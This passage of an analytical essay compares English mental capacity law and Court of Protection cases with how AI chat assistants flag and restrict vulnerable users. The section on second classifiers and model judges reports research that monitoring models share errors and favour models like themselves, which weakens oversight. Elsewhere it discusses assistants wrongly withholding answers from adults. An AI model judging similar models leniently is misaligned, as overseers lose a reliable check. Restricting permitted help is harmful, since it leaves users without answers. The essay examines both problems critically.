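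Some people may also lose access to a second opinion because of the Act. It will stop hospitals from detaining people for treatment on the basis of autism or learning disability alone. In the Forum's report, the legal scholar Lucy Series warns that hospitals could then confine some of these people under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards instead, even if they object. Those safeguards do not include a second opinion on treatment.

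### What makes an opinion independent

Most of the formal rules concern who pays and who chooses the assessor. A second opinion doctor does not work for the patient's consultant or, in that role, for the hospital. Assessors are less clearly independent under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, because the local authority that appoints them often employs them and may also be paying for the placement. If the local authority also runs the care home, the best interests assessor must come from outside the authority.

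Having different employers does not guarantee that two assessors will judge independently. If the psychiatrist reads the surgeon's note that Mrs Kerr "denies the scan is hers" before meeting her, whatever she says about the scan will sound like a symptom. The psychiatrist could reduce this risk by seeing her first, writing down a provisional view, and only then reading the note.

But both doctors rely on the same scan. If the hospital had mixed up two patients' images, Mrs Kerr would be right that the scan belonged to the woman in the next bed, and two honest specialists would have agreed that she was wrong. A third psychiatrist would probably have agreed with them, so checking the name and date of birth on the image would help her more than another interview.

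It is harder to judge whether an assessor should already know the person. The guidance on the safeguards allows a local authority to choose a mental health assessor who does, since this can reduce distress and let the assessor draw on years of observation. Dr M had known H.L. for twenty years, but she would have been a poor choice to check her own decision.

### What a second check adds

A numerical example shows why independence matters. The illustrative check used earlier catches 90% of the people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). If 150 of 100,000 users (0.15%) have the condition, the check flags 135 of them and about 999 other people, so about 12% of its flags are correct, as before.

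Now run a second check, equally accurate, on everyone the first one flagged, and act only if both agree.

| | Flagged, with the condition | Flagged, without it | Flags that are right | Cases missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 135 | 999 | 12% | 15 |
| Two checks, independent errors | 122 | 10 | 92% | 28 |
| Two checks, the second copying the first half the time | 128 | 504 | 20% | 22 |
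| Two checks, identical errors | 135 | 999 | 12% | 15 |

The jump to 92% follows from Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity))

The last term is 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. The odds start at about 1 to 666, so one flag raises them to about 1 to 7. A second flag multiplies them by 90 again, to about 12 to 1, but only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Requiring both flags also means the system misses 13 more people with the condition.

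The third row is probably closer to real life. If the second check repeats the first one's answer in half of cases and is independent in the rest, only 20% of flags are right. A flag is more likely right than wrong only if the copying falls below about 11% of cases, so a modest amount of shared error removes most of the benefit of a second check.

A developer could also act when either check raises a flag. If the checks' errors were independent, this would catch about 148 of the 150 but wrongly flag nearly 2,000 others. That might suit a crisis line, but requiring both checks to agree makes more sense for withholding an answer about antidepressants.

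Both checks detect a condition without testing whether the person can decide, so even 92% is not a finding of incapacity.

### Second classifiers and model judges

Chat assistants already have some second checks, such as ChatGPT's classifiers and routing, which could in principle catch a mistake. But these checks mostly add restrictions rather than lift mistaken ones. A classifier that blocks replies cannot restore a dose schedule that the model left out, and OpenAI did not introduce routing to find users it had restricted by mistake.

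Developers have built something closer to a second opinion for dangerous technical knowledge. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, followed by a reasoning model that checks whether the content is dangerous. In January 2026 Anthropic described a similar system, in which a check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In both systems, the second stage can clear a conversation that the first one flagged. The same design could work for judgments that restrict vulnerable users.

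How much it would help depends on whether the two stages make different mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree about a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

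*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in ability. It also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

These results come from earlier models, and largely from questions with known answers, so the 60% cannot be used directly in the table above. The table should show how often a second model wrongly flags a user whom the first has already wrongly flagged. There is some reason to expect this rate to be high for judgments about distress. If one of OpenAI's taxonomies treats "nothing seems worth the effort" as a warning sign, every system built on it will tend to do the same. A model from another company might respond differently, but it would still have only the same few lines of text,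 much as both of Mrs Kerr's doctors had the same scan.

A developer could measure the overlap using a sample of conversations from people whose condition was known from another source, such as a clinical interview they had agreed to. It could then compare how often each check was wrong with how often both were wrong about the same person. If each wrongly flags 1% of people without the condition, independent checks would both be wrong about roughly one in 10,000 of them. A much higher figure would mean the second check was mostly repeating the first.

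### Where the companies use people

OpenAI has described human review in two situations. In August 2025 it said that a small team trained on its usage policies reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts and may refer imminent threats to the police. At that time OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls. If its systems detect that a teenager with a linked account may be in danger, a small team of "specially trained people" reviews the case, and parents receive an alert if the team sees signs of acute distress. OpenAI did not describe the reviewers as clinicians in either case.

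Anthropic's main published measure for users at risk, described in December 2025, is an automatic classifier that detects possible suicide or self-harm risk in a conversation and shows a banner with helplines. Google says in its privacy information for Gemini that trained reviewers read some conversations to improve its products. It disconnects the conversations from users' accounts first, so a reviewer who found that the assistant had wrongly withheld something could not tell the user.

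So OpenAI has a person review a flag before anyone calls the police or a parent. None of these accounts describes a person who checks whether the assistant wrongly withheld an answer from an adult. That order of priority is sensible, since a police visit does more harm than a withheld answer. It also reflects how many staff such reviews would need. With the illustrative error rates above and 800 million weekly users, a single check would produce about nine million flags a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 20,000 full-time staff. An independent second check before human review would reduce that to about 2,300.

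Privacy is also a serious objection. If reviewers read conversations flagged by a single check, nearly nine in ten of the people whose conversations they read would not have the condition, and many had typed things they would not tell a friend. Reviewers would also sometimes disagree, since even the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI often did.

Human review would also come too late for most restricted answers, because the woman asking about antidepressants will have closed the app within minutes. But a safety summary lasts long enough for someone to compare it with what she wrote. Reviewing only the summaries that are about to change an answer, with her permission, would take far fewer people than reviewing every flag.

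## Evidence from beyond the interview

Mrs Kerr's two doctors interviewed her separately but relied on the same scan. Her daughter could tell them what the scan could not show, such as how her mother had been managing at home and how long she had dreaded anaesthetics. Collateral history like this sometimes matters more than anything the patient says, but it can also mislead, because the people who supply it often want a particular outcome.

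### What records and relatives add

In *Lioubov Macpherson v Sunderland City Council* (Court of Protection, 2025), a psychiatrist, Dr Prabhakaran, described how he normally assesses someone. He spends an hour and a half to two hours with the person, asking about symptoms and life history and observing speech, mood and thinking. He may also consult medical records, relatives and other professionals.

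Sources beyond the interview give the doctor a baseline. A doctor who first meets Mrs Kerr on the ward cannot tell whether her confusion about the scan is new. If her daughter says that Mrs Kerr was doing the crossword last week, the confusion may be new and its cause temporary.

Relatives and carers also see how a person behaves outside the interview, and they may remember what she valued before she was ill. They can check what she says, which sometimes works in her favour. For example, a patient who says that the Queen once gave her a medal may sound deluded, but her son may have a photograph that shows it happened.

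Outside evidence matters most when the decision is in the past. If relatives dispute whether a man could understand a power of attorney he signed three years ago, nobody can now assess him as he was then. In a 2022 case of this kind, Poole said courts would ideally have evidence from carers and family, and records made around the time, including benefits assessments and notes from activity centres.

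### The frontal lobe paradox

Some people do much better in an interview than in the rest of their lives. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes an accountant known as EVR, who had surgery on both frontal lobes. Afterwards his IQ was still above 130 and he scored well on tests of executive function, the abilities people use to plan and carry things out. But he could no longer do his job adequately, and simple tasks took him hours.

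This mismatch is called the frontal lobe paradox, or "knowing-doing dissociation". The Conversation's *Frontal lobe paradox* says that people with such injuries may find tasks such as cooking, paperwork and remembering medication very hard, even though they seem completely normal in a short conversation. One likely explanation is that an interview has clear rules and the assessor provides the structure, while at home nobody tells the person what to do next.

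In 2018, Melanie George and Sam Gilbert argued in *The Neuropsychologist* that everyone who assesses capacity needs to know that fluent answers in an interview can mislead. A passage quoted in Enfield Council's *Executive Capacity 7 Minute Briefing* warns of "disastrous consequences" for patients if assessors ignore this. Most safeguards protect people from being wrongly found incapable, but George and Gilbert were concerned that an assessor may wrongly find that someone can decide about his care, and that he may then lose support he needs. Neuropsychologists writing for the British Psychological Society asked that capacity assessments routinely cover how people manage everyday tasks, using occupational therapists' reports and the views of family.

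The paradox has less research behind it than its reputation suggests. Newstead and colleagues screened 20,537 search results and found only 28 relevant documents. Three were empirical studies and seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000. Only ten documents used the paradox's name or a variant of it, and five of those were news articles. Position articles tended to cite earlier position articles, some by the same authors. A briefing pack for a House of Commons debate cited only George and Gilbert.

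Newstead and colleagues object to calls for changes in law and practice that rest on a few old cases, though they do not dispute that the phenomenon exists or that standard tests miss some impairments. The cases show that someone can talk well and cope badly, but not how common this is. An assessor who meets an articulate man with a head injury therefore has little idea how likely his answers are to be misleading.

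Knowing about the paradox is also dangerous, because an assessor who believes that good answers can hide incapacity will count a bad interview against the person but give him no credit for a good one.

### How much conflict between words and conduct is enough

Current guidance allows an assessor to conclude that a person lacks capacity if that person cannot understand or use the fact that they say one thing and do another when the time comes. But the assessor needs clear evidence that this has happened repeatedly, which a single assessment is unlikely to provide.

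*Executive function and mental capacity practice considerations* (2025) treats repeated mismatches between what a person says and does as a reason to doubt capacity if the person cannot explain them. Suppose Dan, who has a brain injury, correctly tells a social worker that he must take his epilepsy tablets twice a day or he may have a seizure. On her next visit the box is still full, and he says he will start tomorrow. Two weeks later the box is still full, he says the same thing, and he cannot explain what went wrong. The paper recommends combining observing the person with talking to them and to people around them.

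If Dan says instead that the tablets make him feel slow and he would rather risk a seizure, the box is just as full, but he has made a decision that he is entitled to make, even if it is unwise.

Cameron and Codling, in *When mental capacity assessments must delve beneath what people say*, argue that professionals often consider capacity only during the interview, although some assessments must also explore whether the person can carry out the decision. The Act's test is whether someone can decide "at the material time". For Dan, that includes eight o'clock in the morning, when he is alone with the tablets.

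### Judging someone from the papers

Assessors sometimes have to judge capacity without an interview. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report October The Wider Context* (2023) notes that England's chief social worker for adults and a group of principal social workers updated their guidance that year to make clear that assessing capacity without seeing the person is legitimate in some circumstances. The Macpherson case shows that such an assessment may be worth little.

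Lioubov Macpherson's daughter has schizophrenia and lives in a placement approved by the Court of Protection. Ms Macpherson believed professionals were conspiring to torture her daughter, and she posted videos of her online in breach of court orders. In January 2024 Mr Justice Poole sentenced her to four months in prison for contempt. She appealed, but her own lawyers came to doubt that she had the capacity to conduct the appeal. She refused to see a psychiatrist, so the Court of Appeal allowed Dr Prabhakaran to assess her from documents.

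He thought that she could understand and retain the relevant information, but concluded that she probably could not use or weigh it, because her beliefs about persecution did not change in response to evidence and might amount to a delusional disorder. The Official Solicitor, acting on her behalf, argued that she lacked capacity. Sunderland City Council, which had brought the contempt proceedings, argued that she had it, and Ms Macpherson agreed.

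The judge, Theis, who later authorised CG's surgery, ruled that Ms Macpherson had capacity to conduct the appeal and had also had it in January 2024. She gave Dr Prabhakaran's opinion limited weight because he had not met Ms Macpherson, seen her medical records or spoken to anyone who knew her. His other assessments on paper had all concerned the wills of people who had died. His language also shifted between "possibly", "50/50" and "on the balance of probabilities". He had not properly considered what support might help Ms Macpherson or whether she was simply making unwise decisions.

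Theis also relied on papers, but they recorded what Ms Macpherson had done. In May 2023 she had represented herself in an earlier contempt appeal, where she drafted her own grounds and made oral submissions that the judges called "comprehensive". Her lawyers at two previous hearings had been satisfied that she had capacity. Her beliefs had been much the same throughout. At the 2025 hearing she questioned Dr Prabhakaran herself, and Theis found her questions mainly relevant.

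Documents can be good evidence about someone nobody has examined, particularly if they show the person doing the thing in question. Dr Prabhakaran had mostly used them to infer the woman's state of mind from strongly worded opinions. The Official Solicitor's barrister went further and argued that the woman's refusal to be assessed was consistent with delusional beliefs. By that reasoning, anyone who avoids psychiatrists because she distrusts them is providing evidence against herself.

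### Informants who want something

Mrs Kerr's daughter wanted the operation to go ahead because she was frightened for her mother. Another daughter might stand to inherit a house, or be exhausted from years of caring and hope for a nursing home place. Such motives don't make what a daughter says false, and she may still be the only person who knows how her mother lives. The assessor can ask her for incidents and dates, because a neighbour might be able to confirm a report like "she left the gas on twice in March". A statement like "she can't cope any more" is a conclusion, and it may reflect how the daughter is coping rather than how her mother is.

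Professionals can also lean towards one answer, even though they have no inheritance at stake. 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012) describes the case of KK, who was 82, had vascular dementia and Parkinson's disease, and could not move her left side. She wanted to leave her nursing home and return to her bungalow. Every professional involved, and the independent psychiatrist, thought she lacked capacity to decide this.

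They knew from the collateral history that between January and July 2011, while living at home, KK had used her emergency call line 1,097 times, or five or six times a day. These calls had helped persuade the local authority to move her back into the nursing home.

The judge, Baker, nevertheless found that she had capacity. He warned of the "protection imperative", the pull that professionals and judges may feel towards the answer that keeps a vulnerable person safe. It can lead them to ask whether she gives safety enough weight instead of whether she can weigh it at all. He added that courts must also resist sympathy for someone's wish to go home.

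Nobody disputed the number of calls, but Baker reasoned that ringing an emergency service at night because you need someone to talk to does not show that you cannot decide where to live. The council had not properly considered reminders or a night sitter, and it had not given KK full details of the support she could have at home. Staff had reported no similar calls during her recent daily visits to the bungalow.

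KK's own evidence also helped. suesspiciousminds' *an englishwoman's home is her castle (unless she is 82)* quotes the judgment at length. KK admitted that she had used the line too much, called this silly and explained that she had been nervous. Unlike Dan, she could see that her conduct didn't match her plans and explain why. Asked what would happen if she fell, she said, "If I die on the floor, I die on the floor." She had also skipped some visits home because she thought the path might be slippery, which Baker took as clear evidence that she could weigh a risk.

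39 Essex Chambers thought the result might have been very different if KK had not been able to give evidence. The court would then have had only an alarming number and the people who agreed about it.

### What the assessor may disclose

Collecting collateral history usually means talking about the patient, which she may not want. While she has capacity to decide who hears about her health, a doctor should normally respect her refusal, even if her sister would be an excellent source. If she lacks capacity for that decision, someone has to consider whether sharing the information is in her best interests. This can be a dispute in its own right, as in the case of BW, an autistic woman, which was partly about what her sister could know about her care.

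Listening is easier to justify than asking. If Mrs Kerr's daughter telephones the ward because she is worried, the surgeon can hear her out without revealing anything. But calling the daughter himself would disclose that Mrs Kerr is in hospital and that he has doubts about her capacity.

The informant may also want secrecy. A daughter who describes her mother's drinking may ask the doctor not to say who told him. If he relies on the daughter's account, the mother faces a finding based on evidence she has no chance to answer.

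### What an assistant can draw on

The assistant talking to the woman about antidepressants has the current conversation and perhaps some stored memory of earlier ones. Either could contain something like collateral history, but nearly all of it comes from whoever was typing.

| What a doctor gets from collateral history | The nearest thing an assistant has | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
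| A baseline | The tone and content of earlier chats | How she is when she is not using the assistant |
| Observed behaviour | Her own account of what she did | Anyone who saw it |
| Past values | Preferences she mentioned before | Certainty that they were hers, and not a character's or a friend's |
| A check on what she says | Contradictions between one chat and another | A source other than her |

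Memory is therefore closer to old interview notes than to a conversation with her daughter. It can still be useful. If she has written gloomily for two years, a gloomy remark tonight means less than it would from someone who is usually cheerful. A chat history could also reveal a pattern like Dan's, if a user promised every Sunday to ring the clinic and reported every Friday that he had not. Without his explanation, the assistant would not know whether he was unable to make the call or had changed his mind.

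An assistant's stored notes may also describe the wrong person. Doctors' records mostly avoid this problem because hospital staff try to make sure that each file describes the right patient, but an assistant cannot verify who is typing. A husband may use his wife's account to ask about his own overdose, or a nurse may describe a patient in the first person to save time. If the assistant stores such a remark as a fact about the account holder, the error can affect its answers weeks later.

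Fiction makes it harder to judge someone from a conversation alone. A novelist may write a farewell letter for a character, and someone in danger may say that her own letter is for a novel. Transluce's tests showed that treating every story as harmless would be a mistake, but the assistant cannot look at the writer's desk or ask her editor to find out which case this is. Storing the letter as evidence about her would be more reckless than treating it cautiously in the conversation, because the stored note will probably lose the context.

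When an assistant decides to restrict its help, it always judges the person from written material alone, and usually from far less of it than Dr Prabhakaran had. But Ms Macpherson would not meet him, whereas the assistant can ask the woman inquiring about antidepressants for more information.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

ChatGPT can contact someone outside the conversation in a few situations. It can alert parents with linked accounts in what OpenAI calls "limited high-risk situations". On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17, and said it was adding notifications about eating disorders. For adults, the counterpart is a trusted contact, someone the user chooses in advance for OpenAI to contact if the user seems to be in danger. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering this option.

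The two arrangements involve different kinds of permission. An adult can choose someone she trusts, such as her sister, to be alerted about her. A 14-year-old may have linked his account because his father insisted, and he may be afraid of his father. Alerting the father could then make things worse, though a parent is probably the right person to tell for most teenagers in danger.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the teen protections through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), updated on 7 October, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. Researchers had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After the launch, they confirmed that the new mode was on and reran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. The tests used more than 4,000 prompts in total.

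*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gives an account from inside the institute of how testers then tried to trigger parental alerts. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, said that she had cut herself before and wanted to go deeper, and continued for 15 minutes. Another conversation lasted half an hour and included a statement about making a plan "to end it", and some lasted an hour. Across more than a dozen newly linked accounts, no parent received an alert. The testers received four alerts in all, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

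The institute infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a statement is. The results fit that inference, but four alerts are little evidence, and OpenAI disclosed after the tests that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. Fowler replies that testers also saw failures well after that. If each new account had even a one-in-four chance of producing an alert, the chance that a dozen would all produce none is only about 3%. But that figure holds only if the accounts failed independently, and a start-up delay could have prevented alerts on several of them at once.

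The replies also changed after the launch. When clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was warranted, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of responses before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. But ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and it refused sexual roleplay.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the new mode caused these falls, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT in the same weeks. If each round had 100 relevant prompts, chance alone would produce a ten-point gap like the one for hotlines about one time in nine, but with 400 it would be very unlikely. The institute takes money from philanthropists and technology companies, including makers of some products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial control. Its finding about the silent alerts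 is more troubling, because parents who expect ChatGPT to warn them may stop watching for signs themselves.

For alerts to parents, the weaker standard that courts use for interim orders, "reason to believe", seems a better model than the standard for a finding of incapacity. Assessors are supposed to see Dan's conduct contradict his words several times before they make a finding, which may shape his care for years. A single dark remark from a teenager may be a joke or a song lyric, so there is some reason to wait for a pattern before alerting a parent. But an alert is a warning that something may be badly wrong tonight, and a child who mentions suicide for the first time has no history yet.

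### Telling someone and asking someone

Mrs Kerr's surgeon spoke to her daughter to check whether he was right. An alert gives a parent information, but the assistant learns nothing from sending it. The parent may know at once that the alarming message was a monologue for the school play, or that the child has stopped eating at home. Unless the company asks the parent what they know and can use the answer, the judgment won't change and the assistant will keep withholding the same things.

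Asking a parent would be valuable because a parent's mistakes probably have little in common with a classifier's. A father, unlike a second model, sees his son in daily life. But he may also be angry, frightened or wrong about who wrote the message, so his reply would need to be weighed as carefully as any relative's evidence.

Asking a third party about an adult would often be hard to justify. Asking the woman's sister whether the woman has seemed low lately would reveal that she has been discussing her mood with a chat assistant. She may have chosen the assistant because she did not want her sister to know. Advance permission to contact someone in an emergency would not obviously cover a question about antidepressants.

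The assistant could instead suggest that she ask her sister whether she has seemed different since the spring. Nobody would learn anything she had not chosen to tell them, and the answer might help her as much as the assistant. But she could leave out the parts she disliked when she reported back, whereas a doctor who spoke to the sister directly would hear them.

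## Review by a court, and the appeals open to a user

Mrs Kerr grumbled that her doctors were treating the wrong woman, but she let them operate. If she had instead pulled out her drip and demanded to see a judge, a court review would have been the first check outside her surgeon's control. He had explained himself, kept a record and listened to a psychiatrist and her daughter, but he had arranged all of those checks himself.

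### How a dispute reaches the Court of Protection

The Court of Protection has existed in its present form since 2007, and most of its cases concern money. Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2019), in *Taking capacity seriously*, report 241,670 applications between January 2008 and October 2017. Only 0.4% asked for a one-off order about somebody's personal welfare, and another 3.5% concerned deprivation of liberty. They estimate that at least 95% of all applications are uncontentious and never have a hearing.

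No statute lists the health and welfare disputes that must go to court, but judges have said that the public body should apply when there is a dispute, so Mrs Kerr's hospital would make the application. It would have to send evidence that she lacks capacity on a standard form, which a doctor, psychologist, nurse or social worker may complete. The judge could then make interim orders on the weaker standard of "reason to believe" that she lacks capacity, while collecting better evidence.

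Mrs Kerr could also apply herself, without the court permission that a neighbour would need. People confined under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards can challenge the authorisation more directly, under section 21A of the 2005 Act. The judge can end or change it if the person turns out to have capacity or fails to meet another of the six requirements. Legal aid covers these challenges without a means test. This route requires an authorisation, so a resident whom staff no longer count as detained, following the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, would have to bring an ordinary application instead.

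Under section 15, the judge may declare that someone has or lacks capacity for a particular decision, or that something others propose to do is lawful. Under section 16, the judge may make the decision for a person who lacks capacity, or appoint a deputy to make it. A declaration does not order anyone to do anything, which can be useful. In the case of BW, the autistic woman who disliked her antipsychotic drug, her psychiatrist badly wanted to avoid injecting her by force. Everyone present thought it would help BW to hear a judge say that the drug was in her best interests, so the trial judge, Hilder, declared this after finding that BW lacked capacity. BW then agreed to take the drug.

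### Who speaks for the person

Someone who cannot conduct a court case needs a litigation friend, who instructs lawyers for them. If nobody else is suitable, the Official Solicitor takes this role. The Official Solicitor represented the person in 31 of the 40 published capacity disputes that Ruck Keene and colleagues studied. Four people instructed their own solicitors, and one person appeared alone.

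A litigation friend argues for what seems to be in the person's best interests, which may not be what the person wants. When the council appealed in BW's case, arguing that she could decide what her sister was told, the Official Solicitor's barrister, acting for BW, defended the finding that she could not. The Official Solicitor had serious reasons, since BW might have lost her home and her most effective advocate. But it is odd that BW had to rely on the council to argue for her right to decide.

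Series, Fennell and Doughty (2017), in *The Participation of P in Welfare Cases in the Court of Protection*, trace the problem to the court's design. They argue that the court's founders expected "P", the court's name for the person concerned, to take part only through a representative, much as children do in family cases. The European Court of Human Rights has since favoured direct participation. From its rulings, beginning with Shtukaturov's case, Series and colleagues draw three reasons for the person to meet the judge. Respect for the person's dignity calls for it when the decision is this serious. Meeting the person also gives the judge direct evidence of their capacity, so that the judge does not rely entirely on experts. Finally, the person may be able to answer what others have said about them.

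Since 2015 the court's rules have required judges to consider how each person should take part, but published cases don't make clear whether this has changed much. Of the 40 disputes, the person spoke to the judge in 11 of the 33 before 2015 and in 2 of the 7 afterwards. Seven cases are too few to show a trend, and Ruck Keene and colleagues say that in their experience judges now routinely hear from the person, especially in less serious, unpublished cases.

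It is also unclear how a judge may use what he hears on a private visit. Judges have said that these visits are for listening to the person's wishes and helping them feel part of the case, not for gathering evidence. Ruck Keene and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes learn about capacity from them anyway. If so, lawyers cannot test the judge's impression. Hearing Mrs Kerr formally, with her lawyer beside her and breaks when she tires, would be fairer if she could bear it.

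### Why the judge investigates

The Court of Protection is "essentially inquisitorial", as the judge Baker put it in 2011, so the judge decides what the case is about and what evidence it needs. In an ordinary civil trial, each side brings its own evidence and the judge chooses between them. The Court of Protection works differently because the parties cannot settle by agreement whether someone has capacity. If the hospital, the daughter and the litigation friend all thought that Mrs Kerr lacked capacity, they would have no dispute, but they could all be wrong. Nor can a council that loses confidence in its evidence settle the question by conceding, which is why Poole kept AG's case open.

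The judge normally allows one independent expert, whom all the parties, including the person concerned, instruct together. The judge can also order a report from a Special Visitor, a member of a panel of psychiatrists kept for this purpose. Using a single expert saves money, and the expert has no reason to favour one party. But if the expert makes a mistake, there may be nobody in court with the same training to point it out.

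The expert's opinion does not bind the judge, who also hears from carers, relatives and treating doctors and decides on the balance of probabilities.

An appeal is much narrower than a fresh assessment. An appeal judge can intervene only if the first decision was wrong, or was unjust because of a serious irregularity in the proceedings. In BW's case, the London borough of Camden lost on all four of its grounds. One ground was that Hilder had listed a hearing about capacity and then made a declaration about best interests. Lieven found nothing unfair in this, since the council had not objected at the time. A judge hearing an appeal by Mrs Kerr would look for mistakes in the first judge's reasoning rather than start again with the scan.

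### How often judges disagree with the experts

Ruck Keene and colleagues found their 40 disputes by searching 381 judgments of the Court of Protection and 22 appeals from the court's first ten years. The judge found that the person lacked capacity in 22 cases, had it in 13, and had it for some decisions but not others in 5.

| Independent expert evidence | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5 |
| Experts and professionals disagreed | 15 |
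| No disagreement, and the judge accepted the expert view | 16 |
| No disagreement, but the judge rejected the expert view | 4 |

In all four cases where judges rejected an undisputed expert view, they found that the person had capacity. Three were trials, and in each the judge had heard directly from the person. One concerned Z, a young woman with a learning disability and autism. The judge, Cobb, thought the answers the expert had quoted as signs of incapacity "could just as easily have shown merely naivety, immaturity, diffidence, or embarrassment". He found it particularly valuable to hear Z give evidence herself.

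Four in 20 suggests that judges do more than approve what experts say, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The cases are also far from typical, because three-quarters of the trials were before High Court judges, who take the most serious cases, and by the study's rough estimate fewer than one judgment in 200 is published. BW's case shows that a judge can also overrule an expert who thinks the person has capacity. Solicitors Journal's *London Borough of Camden v BW* describes this as rare when the expert is an experienced psychiatrist and no other expert disagrees.

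Hearing from the person may also affect the result, though the study could not establish this. Judges found that the person had capacity in 6 of the 12 cases where the person spoke to them, and in 7 of the 23 where the person did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, and more capable people are probably more likely to speak.

Judges themselves did not always follow the Act closely. In their judgments, they considered whether anyone had tried to help the person decide in only 23 of the 40 cases, and whether the impairment caused the inability in only 21. They considered causation more often after the Court of Appeal stressed it in 2013, in 17 of 25 cases compared with 4 of 15 before. There was no such improvement on support. Because judgments are public, a correction in one case can reach people who were never involved in it.

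None of this shows how often the judges were right. Only one of the 40 judgments recorded what happened to the person afterwards.

### JW and her husband

Rogers (2026) examined an expert's reasoning unusually closely in *Nottinghamshire County Council v JW & Anor*. JW is 57 and has been married to SW for 30 years. They both use wheelchairs and live in separate care homes, and JW wants to live with him again. The council said that he had controlled her and obstructed her medical care. Dr Todd, a clinical psychologist, measured her IQ at 79, the 8th percentile, and called this borderline intellectual functioning, which is less severe than a learning disability.

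In August 2024 Dr Todd thought that JW could not make any of the decisions he had been asked about. Five months later he said that her capacity to decide about her home, her care and her husband depended on whether the council's allegations against her husband were true. So Rogers held a three-day hearing about the conduct of her husband, SW. He found six of the seven allegations proved and concluded that SW's treatment of JW had "a significant abusive element". In his final report, Dr Todd thought that JW could decide about her home and care as long as the options did not include living with SW.

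Rogers treated Dr Todd's expertise with respect but rejected his opinion on every part of the legal test. On the ability to weigh information, Dr Todd had repeatedly written that JW "minimised" the risks of living with her husband. Rogers replied that giving a risk too little weight is different from being unable to weigh it. According to Dr Todd's own notes, JW accepted that SW had obstructed her healthcare and put his own needs first.

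Rogers also doubted that JW had an impairment in the Act's sense. The *Code of Practice* gives "significant learning disabilities" as an example, and hers was milder. If everyone at or below the 8th percentile had a qualifying impairment, about one person in twelve would fall within the court's jurisdiction.

Rogers's third reason was that JW's supposed inability was "because of" SW and not because of an impairment. JW's intellect was the same whichever decision she faced, Dr Todd accepted that she could make most of them, and the difficulty appeared only when SW was involved.

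That last argument is weaker than it looks. A man with a bad knee may walk well on the flat but fall on the stairs, and the knee is still part of the explanation. Low intelligence might likewise matter only under the strain of a controlling marriage. Rogers accepted that JW's intellect was a factor but thought this insufficient, and Dr Todd had not explained how it produced the inability. In any case, Rogers regarded each of his three reasons as enough by itself. 39 Essex Chambers call it rare for a judge to examine in such detail both the cause of the inability and whether the impairment is serious enough.

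JW is therefore free to live with a man who the same judge found had harmed her. Rogers declined to hear argument about the High Court's separate power over vulnerable adults, which Hayden had used in J's case.

The case took two years and involved four full judgments and 2,294 pages of documents. Rogers called the delay unacceptable and regretted the harm that anxiety and uncertainty might have done to JW. JW won, but for those two years she was not free to choose to live with her husband, although nobody had proved that she lacked capacity.

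### Getting to court at all

JW did not have to start her own case, but people who must do so face obstacles that Series and colleagues describe. They may not know they can challenge a finding, and may have nobody to help them apply. The forms for ordinary welfare cases are highly complex and assume that the applicant wants the court to find incapacity. Series and colleagues relied on the law, the rules and a discussion among experts, and did not measure how many people give up. They think the tribunals for patients detained under the Mental Health Act do better in many respects, having involved patients directly from the outset.

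A study of court files from 2014 and 2015 found that whether the court was asked to declare that a person had capacity depended heavily on who applied. Applicants asked for this declaration in only three of 153 ordinary welfare cases, compared with 40% of people who challenged their own confinement under section 21A. Of 52 completed section 21A cases, 8 ended with a finding that the person either had capacity or did not meet the capacity requirement for confinement.

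That is 15%, while local authorities approve 97.5% of the confinements they fully assess. The two figures are compatible because the people who reach a judge are mostly those who object and have someone to help them, and many of the others may plainly lack capacity. But the approvals would also include any resident who had capacity and gave up quietly.

The court's workload has been rising. It received 2,257 applications about deprivation of liberty between July and September 2025, 6% more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly*. Judges made 5,828 orders, up 21%. In the following quarter, the court received 1,315 applications under a streamlined procedure for people confined outside hospitals and care homes. Most of these are requests for permission to confine somebody rather than challenges by the person confined. The June 2026 ruling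 will probably reduce their number.

The court can hear an urgent medical case within days, and Hilder heard BW's case quickly because BW's next injection was due. But by then the proceedings about BW's life as a whole had lasted more than three years.

### Contesting a predicted age

The closest thing in ChatGPT to a formal appeal concerns the user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how its use changes. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

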